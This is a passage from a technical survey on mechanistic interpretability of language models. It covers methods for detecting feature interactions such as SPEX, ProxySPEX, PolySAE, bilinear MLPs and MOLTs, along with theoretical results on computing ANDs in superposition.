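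Zhang and Wang applied the correction to about 2,500 SAE features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small. It reduced the average error by 82% and 86%, but the first-order estimates already had correlations of at least 0.9996 with the true effects, so there was little left to correct. They also patched one feature at a time and took derivatives only through later layers, which are smooth. The test doesn't show whether second-order terms can find a conjunction in a feature with a threshold, and they leave the curvature of the SAE's encoder to future work.

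Tan and colleagues use the cross term only as motivation. They trained a graph neural network on small transformers with known circuits to predict which edges belong to a circuit. Letting the predictor exchange information between connected edges raised its median score from 0.926 to 0.946, where 1 is perfect. They caution that interactions may not be the only reason for the improvement.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patch sets of attention heads together instead of using Taylor terms, and learn from the joint effects which heads to include. Starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them gave better circuits than training on single heads in all three models they tested, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B.

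## Computing interactions among thousands of active features

A prompt can activate thousands of features. In the largest dictionaries Ameisen and colleagues trained, an average of 88 features per token were active for their 18-layer test model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the Haiku rate, a 20-token prompt has 4,700 active features, which form about 11 million pairs and 17 billion triples.

The first-order graph for this prompt requires one backward pass per active feature, or about 4,700. Testing every pair by removal would require the original run, 4,700 runs with one feature removed, and 11 million runs with two removed. At 100 runs per second, testing every pair would take about 31 hours, and testing every triple would take about five and a half years.

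Direct inputs to a single feature are an exception, because the margin test needs no extra passes for them. Interactions that arise over several steps, at a later feature or at the model's output, take a lot of compute.

### Reducing the number of candidates

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to study only a few features. Ma and colleagues study the 16 most active SAE features on each prompt. These form only 120 pairs, and each run takes little compute because only the later layers need recomputing. But the experiment cannot detect interactions with features outside these 16. Activation is also an unreliable guide to importance, since a weakly active feature may still be necessary.

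Another option is to treat a group of similar features as one player, as Ameisen and colleagues do when they suppress a whole group. Ten groups have 1,024 coalitions, few enough to run them all and compute every interaction index exactly. This method doesn't measure interactions within a group, and a person has to choose the groups.

Screening computes a first-order score for every feature, then tests pairs only among the highest-scoring features, such as the 4,950 pairs among the top 100. Screening misses any input that has no effect when tested alone. Scoring features by both noising and denoising would catch the inputs of AND and OR gates, but not those of a two-of-three gate.

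A looser screen requires only one member of each pair to have a high score. With 100 high-scoring features, it leaves about 465,000 pairs. It can find a backup component, which has no effect of its own while the main component works, if removing the main component has some effect.

### One Hessian row at a time

Second derivatives suit the looser screen because one Hessian-vector product gives a feature's cross terms with every other feature. A hundred products would cover the 465,000 pairs, and 4,700 would cover all 11 million pairs. Each product takes two backward passes, so the full matrix would take about twice as many as the first-order graph.

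However, the matrix describes interactions in one output, while the graph contains the edges into every feature. Computing the interactions in every feature's pre-activation would take up to 22 million products. Triples also take a lot of computation, because a third-order calculation fixes two features at a time and so needs a separate pass for each of the 11 million pairs.

The 4,700 products are enough only for derivatives at a single point, which can miss a conjunction completely. Integrated Hessians can detect some of the missed conjunctions, but averaging over 50 points along the path would take 235,000 products. The method is therefore best for proposing pairs to test by removal.

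### Fitting a regression to sampled coalitions

Regression estimates all the pairwise interactions together. The experimenter runs the model on random coalitions of features, records the output for each, and fits a formula with a constant, a coefficient for each feature and a coefficient for each pair. The number of coefficients grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

| Features | Coefficients up to pairs | Coefficients up to triples |
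|---|---|---|
| 16 | 137 | 697 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 166,751 |
| 1,000 | 500,501 | 167 million |
| 4,700 | 11 million | 17 billion |

Ordinary least squares needs at least one coalition per coefficient, and in practice more. Ma and colleagues varied the number of coalitions used to fit their 137 coefficients and checked whether the pairwise formula ranked new coalitions better than a first-order formula. They repeated this for 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

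| Coalitions used for fitting | Coalitions per coefficient | Combinations in which pairs improved the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1.2 | 9 of 18 |
| 192 | 1.4 | 17 of 18 |
| 224 | 1.6 | 18 of 18 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 18 of 18 |

With too few coalitions, a pairwise formula can predict worse than a simpler one because it fits noise. Even between 224 and 256 coalitions, the variance that the pairwise formula left unexplained changed by about 21%. Ma and colleagues do not treat that figure as a precise estimate.

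At 1.9 coalitions per coefficient, regression on 1,000 features would take about 935,000 runs, while removing every pair from the original prompt would take only 500,501. Regression has the advantage of averaging each pair's contrast over many backgrounds, whereas removal measures it only with all the other features present. A standard least-squares fit for 1,000 features would also need about 2 terabytes of memory to store a matrix with 500,501 rows and columns at eight bytes per entry.

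If most coefficients are zero, the LASSO can estimate them from fewer coalitions by adding a penalty that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. Kang and colleagues recommend it when there are few inputs and the interactions are small, and found that applying it to Fourier coefficients usually predicted the output better than Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf. But the program still has to list every candidate group, which means 167 million coefficients for groups of up to three among 1,000 features.

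### SPEX

In February 2025, Kang and colleagues released SPEX, a method that finds interactions among as many as 1,000 inputs without listing the candidate interactions. It assumes that nearly all the Fourier coefficients of the output are close to zero (sparsity) and that the large ones belong to small groups of inputs. If so, a few hundred coefficients describe the output well, and the method has to find which groups they belong to.

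SPEX first gives each input a random label of eight binary digits. A group's label has a 1 in each position where an odd number of its members have a 1. With three-digit labels, for example, inputs labelled 011 and 110 form a pair labelled 101. SPEX then runs one coalition for each of the 256 subsets of the eight digit positions. Each coalition contains the inputs whose labels have an odd number of 1s in the chosen positions.

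A Fourier transform turns the 256 outputs into 256 sums, one for each possible label, and each sum adds up the coefficients of all the groups with that label. With 1,000 inputs, each sum covers an enormous number of groups, but if only a few hundred coefficients are large, many of the sums will contain just one large coefficient.

Such a sum gives the approximate size of the large coefficient but not the group it belongs to. To identify the group, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with a fixed set of inputs flipped, so that present inputs become absent and absent ones become present. A group's coefficient changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of the group's members, and otherwise stays the same. Repeating this with different sets produces a pattern of signs that can identify the group.

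Suppose there are seven inputs and the group has only one member. Three flips are enough:

| Flipped inputs | Sign of the coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | reversed |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | unchanged |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | reversed |

The member must be input 5, the only input in the top and bottom sets but not the middle one. However, the pair of inputs 1 and 4 would give the same signs, so identifying larger groups takes more flips. SPEX uses a BCH code, an error-correcting code designed for noisy communication channels, to choose which sets to flip. The version Kang and colleagues use can identify any group of up to five inputs.

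For 1,000 inputs, the code uses 55 flips. SPEX also runs the unflipped coalitions and repeats the procedure with three sets of random labels, which makes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model calls. No call depends on the result of another, so they can all run in parallel. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. For ten inputs, SPEX still needs 16,128 calls, while running every coalition takes 1,024, so SPEX has no advantage.

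The smaller coefficients in a sum act as noise and can make some signs wrong. Kang and colleagues prove that the code still identifies the group if the wrong signs and the group's members total at most five. The code can therefore identify a pair despite three wrong signs, but is guaranteed to identify a group of five only if every sign is right. SPEX can sometimes correct more errors by trying alternatives for the least certain signs.

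After identifying a group, SPEX checks that its label matches the sum, subtracts its coefficient from the corresponding sum in all three sets, and searches again. The subtraction can separate two large coefficients that share a label. Two groups have the same label in a given set with probability 1/256, so they will probably have different labels in another. SPEX can identify one of them there and subtract its coefficient from the shared sum, leaving the other as the only large coefficient in that sum.

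Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews and two question-answering datasets. DROP's questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph, and HotpotQA's require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives the share of variance in the model's output that each method predicted on new random coalitions. A dash means a second-order fit was impractical.

| Task and inputs | Best first-order method | Second-order Faith-Banzhaf | SPEX |
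|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

SPEX beat the first-order methods on every task and at every length. Its main advantage over exhaustive interaction methods is that it can still run when they can't. On HotpotQA, the second-order fit was slightly better than SPEX with 32 to 63 sentences, and with 16 to 31 sentences a third-order fit scored 0.72 against 0.67 for SPEX. On the longest reviews, SPEX kept only about 82 coefficients, fewer than one for every ten words. The resulting explanation is compact but leaves 29% of the variance unexplained.

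The groups SPEX finds can also make sense to a person. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction it found was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. An exhaustive search would have had to check 341,376 triples.

Because SPEX needs only a model's outputs, it also works on closed models. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

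### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of calls per prompt are too many for a large model. In May 2025, Butler and colleagues introduced ProxySPEX, which also assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a group has a large Fourier coefficient, the smaller groups within it usually do too.

To test this assumption, they took 20 examples each from a movie-review task and an image-captioning task, and ran SPEX until it predicted more than 90% of the variance. They then listed the groups of features with the largest coefficients and checked how many of each group's subsets with one fewer member were also on the list. On average, more than 80% were. The check covers only outputs that SPEX could describe well, so it doesn't show that interactions are hierarchical where SPEX fails.

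Conjunctions fit the assumption well. The Fourier coefficients of an AND have the same size for every subset of its inputs, so the smaller groups always accompany the larger ones. Exclusive-or violates it because it has a coefficient for the pair but none for either input.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random coalitions and then trains gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the outputs. A decision tree checks whether one input is present, then another, until it reaches a predicted value. Boosting adds up many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they can first check an input that matters by itself and then check others that change its effect.

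The Fourier coefficients of a tree can be computed exactly from its structure, without further model calls. At each question, for each group of inputs, the program adds the coefficients from the "absent" and "present" branches and assigns half the sum to that group. It assigns half their difference (absent minus present) to that group plus the input in the question.

For example, a tree that computes a two-input AND tests input 1 and, if it is present, tests input 2. The test of input 2 gives 0 if the input is absent and 1 if it is present, so its coefficients are ½ for the empty group and −½ for input 2. The "absent" branch of the test of input 1 is always 0. Combining the two branches gives ¼ for the empty group, −¼ for each input and ¼ for the pair, which are the correct coefficients for an AND.

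The program adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps the largest ones. About 200 were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy in the review and captioning tasks.

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX to reach the same accuracy. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for reviews with the small DistilBERT model and fivefold for image captions, partly because training the trees also takes time. With the same limited number of calls, SPEX often did no better than a first-order LASSO, while ProxySPEX clearly beat it.

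These savings may not carry over to thousands of inputs. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n calls for n inputs, or about 20,000 to 80,000 for 1,000 inputs, compared with 43,008 for SPEX. The formula is only a rule of thumb, and they used a much smaller multiple, about 0.38, to study how 50,000 training images affected an image classifier. Each coalition in that study needed its own trained classifier, so they used 300,000 that earlier researchers had trained. Their evidence from the study is mostly visual; for example, many of the redundant groups contain near-identical pictures.

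### Interactions among attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, studying 96 at a time from three early, three middle or three late layers. For each of 5,000 random coalitions of heads, they set the outputs of heads outside the coalition to zero, scaled up the remaining outputs to compensate, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Each coalition took about 1.7 seconds on one GPU, so all 5,000 took roughly 2.5 hours. A pairwise regression for 96 heads would have 4,657 coefficients, too many to estimate reliably from 5,000 coalitions.

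They then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep. On 111 new questions, the models pruned this way were more accurate than both those pruned with a first-order LASSO and the best of 5,000 random choices. This held in all three groups of layers and at every level of pruning they tested. The consistency is encouraging because, with so few questions, a single accuracy score has a standard error of more than four percentage points.

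Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variance in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Part of this share may come from using accuracy as the output, which can make heads with additive effects appear to interact. Repeating the experiment with logit differences would show how much of the pattern remains.

### From words and heads to features

The players in these experiments were words, sentences, image patches, attention heads or training images. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Butler and colleagues applied their method to dictionary features. Ma and colleagues studied features, but with ordinary regression and only 16 at a time. For 4,700 features, the SPEX formula gives about 50,700 model calls, which is feasible for a small model, though the results might not be accurate.

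Random coalitions leave out about half of the players. A movie review often still sounds positive or negative with half its words missing, but a model that loses half of its active features may no longer perform the behaviour at all. Interactions measured in that state may be poor evidence of how the features interact on the original prompt.

Random coalitions also rarely contain all the inputs of a large conjunction. About 3% contain all the inputs of a five-input AND, and 0.1% contain all those of a ten-input AND, or about 42 of the 43,008 runs that SPEX would make for 1,000 inputs. Increasing the probability of keeping each feature from 50% to 90% would raise the figure for the ten-input AND to 35%. SPEX's coded coalitions don't allow this, but regression and decision trees can use coalitions of any size. Ma and colleagues, for example, also tried a probability of 75%.

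### When sparsity fails

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the output isn't sparse, and a simple mechanism can produce such an output. Suppose a feature receives 101 equal inputs and is active when at least 51 of them are present. The network needs only a sum and a threshold to compute this, but the inputs are interchangeable, so all 166,650 triples have the same nonzero Fourier coefficient. Millions of larger groups also have nonzero coefficients. SPEX has only 256 sums in each of its three sets, far too few to separate them. Longer labels would help a little, but each extra digit doubles the number of model calls.

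Large conjunctions aren't sparse in the Fourier basis either. A ten-input AND has 1,024 equally small coefficients, which SPEX would have trouble distinguishing from noise. Its code is also designed for groups of up to five.

ProxySPEX can fail even when the output is sparse. In one simulation, Butler and colleagues built a function from ten random groups of five inputs, with no coefficients for any smaller group. No single input had an effect on average, so the trees had no useful first split and predicted the function poorly. SPEX doesn't depend on smaller groups in this way.

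Testing the fitted formula on new coalitions can reveal many of these failures, but a formula can miss a large conjunction and still score highly. This is because, under random coalitions, a single input contributes about 256 times as much variance as a ten-input AND with the same effect on the output.

The table compares the methods for one prompt and one output. The last column gives the largest number of players in the experiments described so far.

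| Method | Interactions covered | Model passes for 1,000 players | Largest demonstrated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | None | 1 backward | Thousands of features |
| All coalitions | Every order | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forward | About 20 inputs |
| Removing every pair | Pairs, in the original prompt only | 500,501 forward | 184 selected pairs of neurons |
| Hessian rows at one point | Pairs, for small changes | 2,000 backward | Not yet tested on pairs of features |
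| Integrated Hessians, 50 points | Pairs, along a path | 100,000 backward | Up to 500 inputs |
| Pairwise regression | Pairs, averaged over backgrounds | About 935,000 forward | 16 SAE features; 63 words or sentences |
| SPEX | Groups of up to about five | 43,008 forward | More than 1,000 words |
| ProxySPEX | Any order the trees can learn | About 20,000–80,000 forward | 96 attention heads; 512 words; 50,000 training images |

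## Dictionaries that represent interactions explicitly

Researchers use regression and coalition sampling to look for interactions among features from a purely additive dictionary. They can instead include products of features in the dictionary and learn the products' weights during training. They can then look up a suspected conjunction instead of searching millions of coalitions for it.

### A polynomial decoder

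Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add terms for pairs and triples of features to an ordinary SAE's sum of decoder vectors:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i, b is a constant, and the vectors aᵢ, bᵢⱼ and cᵢⱼₖ are the directions that a feature, pair and triple contribute, respectively. Training also sets λ₂ and λ₃. If both are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE. The encoder does not change.

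The main example is the word "Starbucks". An additive decoder can give the company its own feature, or it can represent the company as "star" plus "coffee", which would look the same as a mention of a star and coffee together. A pair term lets the two features contribute a third direction for the brand. However, the product zᵢzⱼ is nonzero whenever both features are active at a token, so the decoder adds the brand direction even in text unrelated to Starbucks, unless other terms cancel it.

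Storing a separate direction for every pair would be impractical. The dictionary for GPT-2 small has 16,384 features, which form 134 million pairs, and their directions would take 103 billion parameters. PolySAE instead gives each feature 64 numbers uᵢᵣ and computes the pair terms as

Σᵣ (Σᵢ zᵢuᵢᵣ)² cᵣ,

where r runs from 1 to 64 and each cᵣ is a learned direction. Squaring a sum produces products. If "star" contributes 1.0 to one of the 64 sums and "coffee" contributes 1.2, the square is 2.2² = 4.84. Alone, the two features would give 1.00 and 1.44, so the remaining 2.40 is their interaction. Multiplying out shows that the direction for a pair is bᵢⱼ = Σᵣ uᵢᵣuⱼᵣcᵣ. The triple terms use cubes in the same way.

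These factors add about 690,000 parameters to the GPT-2 dictionary, or less than 3%, but they restrict the directions for all 134 million pairs to a space of at most 64 dimensions. Koromilas and colleagues found that using more than 64 factors did not improve the reconstruction, and conclude that interactions are low-dimensional. The same result would occur if products contributed little to the reconstruction.

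### Comparison with ordinary SAEs

The experiments used residual-stream activations from four models with up to about 2 billion parameters, and tested three rules for choosing the active features. The table gives the results for the Top-k rule. The F1 score, where 100 is perfect, measures how well a simple classifier can sort texts by topic, sentiment, language and similar properties using only one or five features. The five-feature scores are the one-feature scores plus the reported gains.

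| Model | Reconstruction error, SAE / PolySAE | F1 with one feature, SAE / PolySAE | F1 with five features, SAE / PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.52 / 0.55 | 67.1 / 77.9 | 82.3 / 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 0.04 | 71.2 / 77.0 | 81.4 / 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 / 0.23 | 75.9 / 81.9 | 86.1 / 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 / 1.65 | 67.7 / 68.4 | 84.6 / 77.6 |

The products did not make the reconstruction more accurate. Across the 12 combinations of model and rule, PolySAE's error was higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven, equal in two and lower in three. Since an ordinary SAE is a special case of PolySAE, a well-trained PolySAE should do at least as well. If the activations contained large products that the ordinary SAE was missing, we would expect the error to fall.

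PolySAE improved the one-feature F1 score in all 12 combinations, by about 8 points on average. This is indirect evidence at best for the value of products, because the classifier uses only single encoder features, not products. The scores may have improved because the pair terms absorb some of the variation between contexts, leaving the individual features cleaner. But some of the largest gains came from identifying the language of a text, which doesn't obviously require combining concepts. With five features, the advantage was smaller for GPT-2 small, and for Gemma-2-2B the ordinary SAE was ahead by 7 points.

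### Interaction strength and co-occurrence

Koromilas and colleagues score a pair by the length of its direction, scaled by λ₂:

Bᵢⱼ = λ₂ ‖Σᵣ uᵢᵣuⱼᵣcᵣ‖.

The score depends only on the trained weights. Co-occurrences were counted in a million texts to check that the score doesn't merely reflect how often two features appear together. The correlation between Bᵢⱼ and co-occurrence was 0.06. An ordinary SAE has no pair weights, so the covariance of the two activations was used instead, and its correlation with co-occurrence was 0.82.

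The low correlation rules out one trivial explanation of the scores, that a high Bᵢⱼ simply means a pair is common. It does not show that the scores capture meaning, because random pair weights would also have a correlation near zero. The high correlation for covariance is unsurprising, since covariance measures how two features vary together.

The pairs themselves provide more direct evidence. A feature for the ending "-ers" interacts with one for administration on the word "Administrators", and features for "business" and "man" interact on "businessman". The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how well example sentences matched the combined meaning of two features, for 70,000 of the 292,361 pairs with a non-negligible Bᵢⱼ. Of the rated pairs, 12% scored above 0.9. Interpreting that figure requires the rate for pairs that are often active together but have a low Bᵢⱼ, because sentences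 about coffee and stars, for example, may well fit a combined concept whatever the decoder's weights are.

They also tested whether the dictionary can steer GPT-2 small towards 27 combined concepts. In one test, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model complete a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL", while the directions from an ordinary SAE produced "Trans Mountain pipeline". PolySAE's directions raised the rank of the target word in 71% of 324 tests and did better than the SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. But they added only the two single-feature directions, aᵢ + aⱼ, and left out the pair direction bᵢⱼ, so the experiment supports the quality of PolySAE's individual features but does not test its interactions.

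### Predicting what an SAE leaves out

Products can also serve as a correction to an existing SAE. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained an SAE with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from its features. The second model is a neural factorization machine. It has a linear part and a nonlinear part, which gives each feature a vector vᵢ of 300 numbers and computes

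½[(Σ vᵢfᵢ)² − Σ (vᵢfᵢ)²] = Σ vᵢvⱼfᵢfⱼ,

where fᵢ is a feature's activation, the multiplication is entry by entry, and the sum on the right runs over pairs of different features. Unlike PolySAE, it subtracts the squares of single features. A small network then turns the result into a correction. Because that network is nonlinear too, the method mixes pairs with larger groups, as Claflin acknowledges.

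The correction reduced the error by 23.4%, from 0.367 to 0.281. Linear terms made up 95.5% of the correction's magnitude and nonlinear terms 4.5%. The SAE's decoder is already linear, and if a decoder is the best linear fit to its features, no linear function of those features can predict its error. The linear part was therefore probably repairing damage done when Claflin restricted the SAE to its 250 most active features for this comparison. This makes the 4.5% a share of the correction to a weakened dictionary, not of the model's computation.

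In a second version, Claflin trained the SAE and the factorization machine together. The error was 0.162, compared with 0.275 for an SAE alone, although the added parts held about a third of the combined model's 496 million parameters. Claflin also measured how much the language model's predictions changed when a reconstruction replaced the real activations. The linear correction alone reduced this change by 50.9%, the nonlinear one alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Linear terms could therefore provide most of the improvement that came from the products.

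The evidence for a specific interaction comes from one feature. Claflin trained another SAE on the internal vectors of the factorization machine and ran it on texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. Of its 7,500 features, he chose the one whose activity differed most across the four conditions. He then fixed that feature's activity at several values and measured the change in the logits of four groups of words, such as "therefore" (formal, neutral) and "totally" (informal, emotional). An analysis of variance found an interaction between formality and emotion (F = 5.06, p = 0.027), mainly because the logits of the informal, emotional words moved in the opposite direction from the rest.

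This is a small test of one selected feature in one model, with a modest p-value, and the paper doesn't give the number of texts. It also measures a different kind of interaction from the four-run contrast, because it changes only one internal feature and treats formality and emotion as properties of the output words. The result shows that the feature's effects on vocabulary are not a simple sum of a formality effect and an emotion effect, but it doesn't show that the model needed formality and emotion together to activate the feature.

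### Reading interactions from bilinear layers

Products are easier to trust as a description of the computation when the network itself multiplies. The gated MLPs in many current models do this, but they pass one of the two factors through a nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, remove that function, so that each neuron simply multiplies two weighted sums of its input:

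(w · x)(v · x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

For any output direction, a weighted sum of the matrices wvᵀ gives a single interaction matrix Q, which can be made symmetric without changing the output. The output resembles an attention score, except that both factors come from the same token position. If the input is a sum of features with activations zᵢ, and qᵢⱼ is the entry of Q for features i and j, their four-run contrast is 2qᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ, whatever other features are present. The interaction can therefore be read from the weights, without the multiple backgrounds and integration paths that a threshold gate requires. This applies to a single layer's output, before any later threshold.

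The matrix can also be broken down into eigenvectors, which rewrites the output as a weighted sum of squares. An AND takes two of them:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

If only one input is present, the squares cancel. A conjunction of two inputs should therefore appear as one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size.

Pearce and colleagues found nearly this pattern in a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its largest interactions pair features for negation with features that promote negative words, and neither group has much effect by itself. The model seems to reverse an expected "bad" into "good" after a negation. The two largest eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation using only their eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with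 the feature's activation, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

They chose this circuit by hand as a clear example. Across three models with 6 to 16 layers, an approximation using two eigenvectors reached a correlation above 0.75 for most output features. These correlations cover only inputs on which the feature was active, so they don't measure how well the approximation predicts when a feature is off.

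The main disadvantage is that the model must be trained with bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues report that such models reach the same loss as the usual gated ones for equal training time, and a slightly worse loss for equal data. For models with ordinary layers, the dictionary has to compute the products instead. Dooms and Wiggins (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, put them in the encoder, where PolySAE has none, so each feature is a quadratic function of the activation. They report consistently lower reconstruction error in language models.

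### Gates that select a linear map

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace an MLP with a set of linear maps, each with its own gate. Their method, called MOLT, computes

Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx.

The first factor is a gate that opens when the input matches eₜ strongly enough, and the second is a linear map that acts on the whole input. A source feature contributes through the map only if the gate is open, so each contribution is a conjunction of the gate's condition and the content the map passes on. A transcoder feature, by contrast, always writes in the same direction, and its input determines only the strength.

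This difference matters most when one rule covers many cases. A transcoder represents addition with lookup-table features, one for each combination of digits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, a MOLT can represent addition as a rotation, which applies to every starting number.

With the same number of active units, the smallest MOLTs reconstructed the output of Claude 3.5 Haiku's middle-layer MLP more accurately than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In a smaller model, MOLTs also matched the original MLP's response to tiny input changes more closely than transcoders did. But a MOLT's explanation isn't necessarily as simple as a transcoder's with the same number of active units, because each MOLT unit is much larger. A transcoder feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, whereas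 the largest maps in a MOLT contain 1,024 vectors in addition to the gate.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. Their maps share most of their parameters and differ only in how they rescale each entry of the output. For GPT-2 small, this sharing reduces the parameters needed for 21,490 maps from 51 billion to about 19 million. The method was also more accurate than transcoders at a given sparsity in four models with up to 3 billion parameters. But the maps act on a dense vector of hidden units, so a sparse gate shows when a map applies but not which features it combines.

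Lindsey and colleagues can label each edge of an attribution graph with the maps that carried it, which shows a condition that the edge's weight alone does not. Finding what opened the gate requires a further attribution, as it does for an attention pattern. Their results are preliminary, and some labels explain little. Many edges passed through maps selected by words such as "is", and a "France" feature reached a "Paris" feature through a "France" map, which repeats the source instead of adding a second condition.

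### Describing a conjunction and computing one

A product term in an SAE's decoder describes what an activation contains, but does not necessarily describe how the network computed it. Suppose an MLP neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1) and writes the result along some direction. A polynomial decoder could represent the amount written along that direction as the product ab. The two expressions are equal when a and b are each 0 or 1, but not in general.

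| a | b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the neuron needs only one input if that input is strong enough, while the product always needs both. A researcher who relied on the decoder would predict the wrong result of that intervention.

There may also have been no combining step. If "Starbucks" is a single token, its embedding can carry the meaning of the brand from the start, yet a decoder could still describe the vector as "star" times "coffee". To show that the model combines the two, an experimenter would have to measure their four-run contrast at an earlier layer, with the strength of the brand direction as the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), draws the same distinction by placing evidence on a scale from the presence of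 a feature in an activation to an explanation of the network's computation, where the upper end requires interventions. Representing a feature and computing it also differ in theory, because for some families of logical tasks a network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

Transcoders come closer than SAEs to capturing an MLP's computation because they have to predict its output from its input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that an SAE is given the vector it must reconstruct and only has to find a sparse code for it, whereas a transcoder must also learn which inputs lead to which outputs. In a transformer with sparse MLPs, whose true features were known, transcoders outperformed SAEs on every measure. The forum post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* reports cases in which SAEs missed the direction that mattered for the computation because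 they had split it into several features.

A transcoder can represent a conjunction without product terms, because a threshold or a negative bias lets a single feature act as an AND gate. The conjunction then appears in an attribution graph as a single node, and the margin test can identify which inputs must be present for the node to activate.

If 100 modifiers combine with 100 nouns to give 10,000 distinct meanings, a transcoder may need 10,000 conjunction features, while a product decoder needs 200 features and a few shared factors. This reduction depends on the meanings following a pattern. With 64 factors, a product decoder cannot give 10,000 unrelated meanings independent directions, so for idioms and brand names, a separate feature for each combination may be the more accurate description.

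## How common conjunctive computation is in language models

An MLP layer can compute many more ANDs than it has neurons, as long as few inputs are active at once. If each AND needed its own neuron, conjunctions would have to be rare, because a thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs and most language models have far fewer neurons than that in an MLP layer.

### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) studies a layer that has to compute the AND of every pair of its binary inputs (0 or 1). The construction connects each ReLU neuron to a random subset of the inputs and gives it a bias of −1. A neuron with one active input receives 1 − 1 = 0 and stays off, while a neuron with two receives 2 − 1 = 1 and turns on. To read the AND of two inputs, we average the neurons connected to both.

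Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 40,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each input with probability 1/20. A given pair of inputs then shares about 100 neurons. The table shows the average activation of those neurons when three inputs are active.

| Active inputs | Correct answer | Average readout |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of the pair and one other | 1 | 1.05 |
| One member and two others | 0 | 0.10 |
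| Three others | 0 | 0.007 |

A cut-off at 0.5 gives the correct answer in each case, so the layer computes about 12 ANDs per neuron. The small errors come from other active inputs that reach the same neurons, and they grow with the number of active inputs. With one member of the pair and ten other inputs active, the average readout would be 0.5.

Hänni and colleagues prove that, for d inputs with a fixed limit on how many are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to (log d)⁸/ε² is enough to keep the error to at most ε. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, meaning that they are represented in fewer than d dimensions, the number grows roughly as √d/ε². The number of pairs grows as d², so when d is large, the network can use far fewer neurons than there are pairs.

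The saving in neurons may not be large at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log d)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs, which is one-twentieth of the 500 billion pairs those inputs form. But an error of 0.1 multiplies the figure by 100, making it larger than the number of pairs, and the theorem leaves another constant unspecified. The theorem guarantees a small error for every pair and every allowed input, so a network could probably use fewer neurons if occasional mistakes were acceptable.

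Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider an architecture that must be able to compute any chosen list of N pairwise ANDs, in any order. The same pairs can be listed in N! orders, so the weights must contain about N log N bits to specify one of them. A layer of width m has about m² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, the width must be at least proportional to √(N log N). Ignoring constants, computing a million ANDs takes at least about 4,500 neurons per layer, while storing which of the million answers are true takes a width proportional to log N, or about 20.

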